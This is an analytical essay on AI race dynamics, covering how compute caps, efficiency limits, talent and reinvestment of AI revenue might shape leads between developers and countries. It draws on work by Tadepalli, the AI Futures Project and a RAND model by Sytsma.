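If AI research were fully automated, a developer's share of compute would affect the length of its lead more than it does now. This example assumes that experiments don't hold research back and that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the speed of research. Among five developers, the leader has 40% of the compute and the others have 15% each. If each rival would take eight months to reach runaway progress, the leader would take three. With the leader capped at 25% and the others sharing the rest equally, the leader would take 4.8 months and each rival 6.4.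 The cap would cut the lead from five months to about 1.6, when a few weeks could add more capability than a year does now.

If r is above 1 on fixed hardware, though, the cap would only delay the explosion, not prevent it. Developers with equal compute could also start at different times, and the one that started first would pull further ahead. Under any cap on total compute, a developer could add automated researchers by moving chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI used about half its 2025 compute for research, so it could have nearly doubled its research compute this way. A developer might accept the lost revenue if a few months of fast progress were likely to give it a decisive lead.

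Tadepalli suggests that a government could target efficiency instead. In his baseline, lowering the efficiency returns by about 6%, from 1.07 to 1, would rule out an explosion however quickly capability improved. This would be far harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because governments would have to measure and restrict research inside companies. His range for the returns is also wide, so the necessary reduction could be much larger than 6%, or no reduction might be needed.

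There is some evidence that extra inference compute produces less research than the loop requires. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR test in which AI agents worked on speeding up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human researchers kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. This was one test on one task. If it is typical, a developer with twice as many agents would not do research twice as fast, and the leader in the example would gain less from its extra chips.

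### Whether compute decides the race

In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project argues that compute will decide which country leads in AI, because talent can't make up for a shortage of it. In its model, one project gets a thousand times as much research talent, with every AI researcher as good as the best human, but progress speeds up only 25-fold because researchers need compute to test their ideas. China's possible two- to fourfold advantage in human talent would therefore barely matter.

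That conclusion doesn't follow from the 25-fold figure. Getting that speed-up from a thousandfold increase is close to the σ = 1 row in the table above, where four times as many researchers do about twice as much research. Early additions to a workforce speed up research more than later ones, so a modest advantage in talent could matter even if an enormous one brings disappointing returns.

The project's argument gets more support from its claim that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. If a company divides its budget efficiently, each input's share of spending roughly equals the percentage gain in output from 1% more of that input. On that reasoning, four times the staff would raise output by only about 22%. However, OpenAI's compute also serves customers, so the spending ratio overstates how much its research depends on compute.

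The AI Futures Project also argues that methods leak too easily for one country to keep a large advantage in them. Automated research would weaken this argument, because AI researchers don't change employers, and a company could share their discoveries with only a few staff.

Concentration matters more for a cap, because a cap in only one country could move the lead abroad only if another country had enough chips and concentrated them. The project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. In its scenario, China puts 10% of the world's compute into one national project, while the leading American project has 15 to 20%. A 25% cap among the five leading American developers would have limited each to less than 8% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so a Chinese project with 10% would have had more. If the United States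 had 16 times as much compute as China, as 80,000 Hours estimates for late 2026, China's whole stock would be less than a capped American developer could have.

### Leads that pay for themselves

A lead can also grow without automated research if the leader earns more from AI and invests the money in staying ahead. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models this for RAND as a contest between two economies. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when the economic effects of its AI lead widen that lead until no feasible policy would let the follower restore the balance.

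The model tracks gaps between the leader and the follower in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. Without the hardware limit and some constant terms, the equations for the gaps in quality x and use z are

rate of change of x = −a × x + b × z

rate of change of z = c × x − d × z

Here a and d measure how quickly each gap would close by itself, for instance through imitation, while b and c measure how strongly each gap widens the other. The gaps grow if b × c is greater than a × d. For example, if each gap would shrink by 10% a year by itself but widens the other by 15% a year, equal gaps both grow by 5% a year. This can happen without self-improving AI in either economy, which is why Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion sufficient but not necessary for lasting dominance.

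A shortage of chips can give the follower time to catch up by limiting how widely the leader can use its AI. But if the leader uses its extra income to buy chips faster than the follower can, hardware becomes a barrier to catching up. A cap on compute share would interrupt this part of the loop by stopping the hardware gap from growing. In Sytsma's model, the cap would have to apply to whole economies, since a cap on each company would still let a country with more companies use more chips.

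In simulations over wide ranges of assumptions, some leads faded and others grew into extreme dominance. Intervention worked much better while the gap was small. It could delay or prevent a lead built on investment, but it had little effect on an established intelligence explosion. The model assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task and that countries can deploy it reliably, so it describes a possible future economy better than it describes competition between developers in 2026.

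The developers' record so far fits neither outcome neatly. Anthropic's growing revenue paid for much more compute, as the reinvestment loop predicts. But Meta narrowed its gap behind OpenAI with chips paid for by advertising, and Google DeepMind fell further behind although its parent company owned more AI chips than anyone else. As long as companies can fund AI from other businesses or from investors, a leader's income from AI won't by itself shut rivals out. Sytsma's loop would be stronger if most of the money available for chips came from AI.
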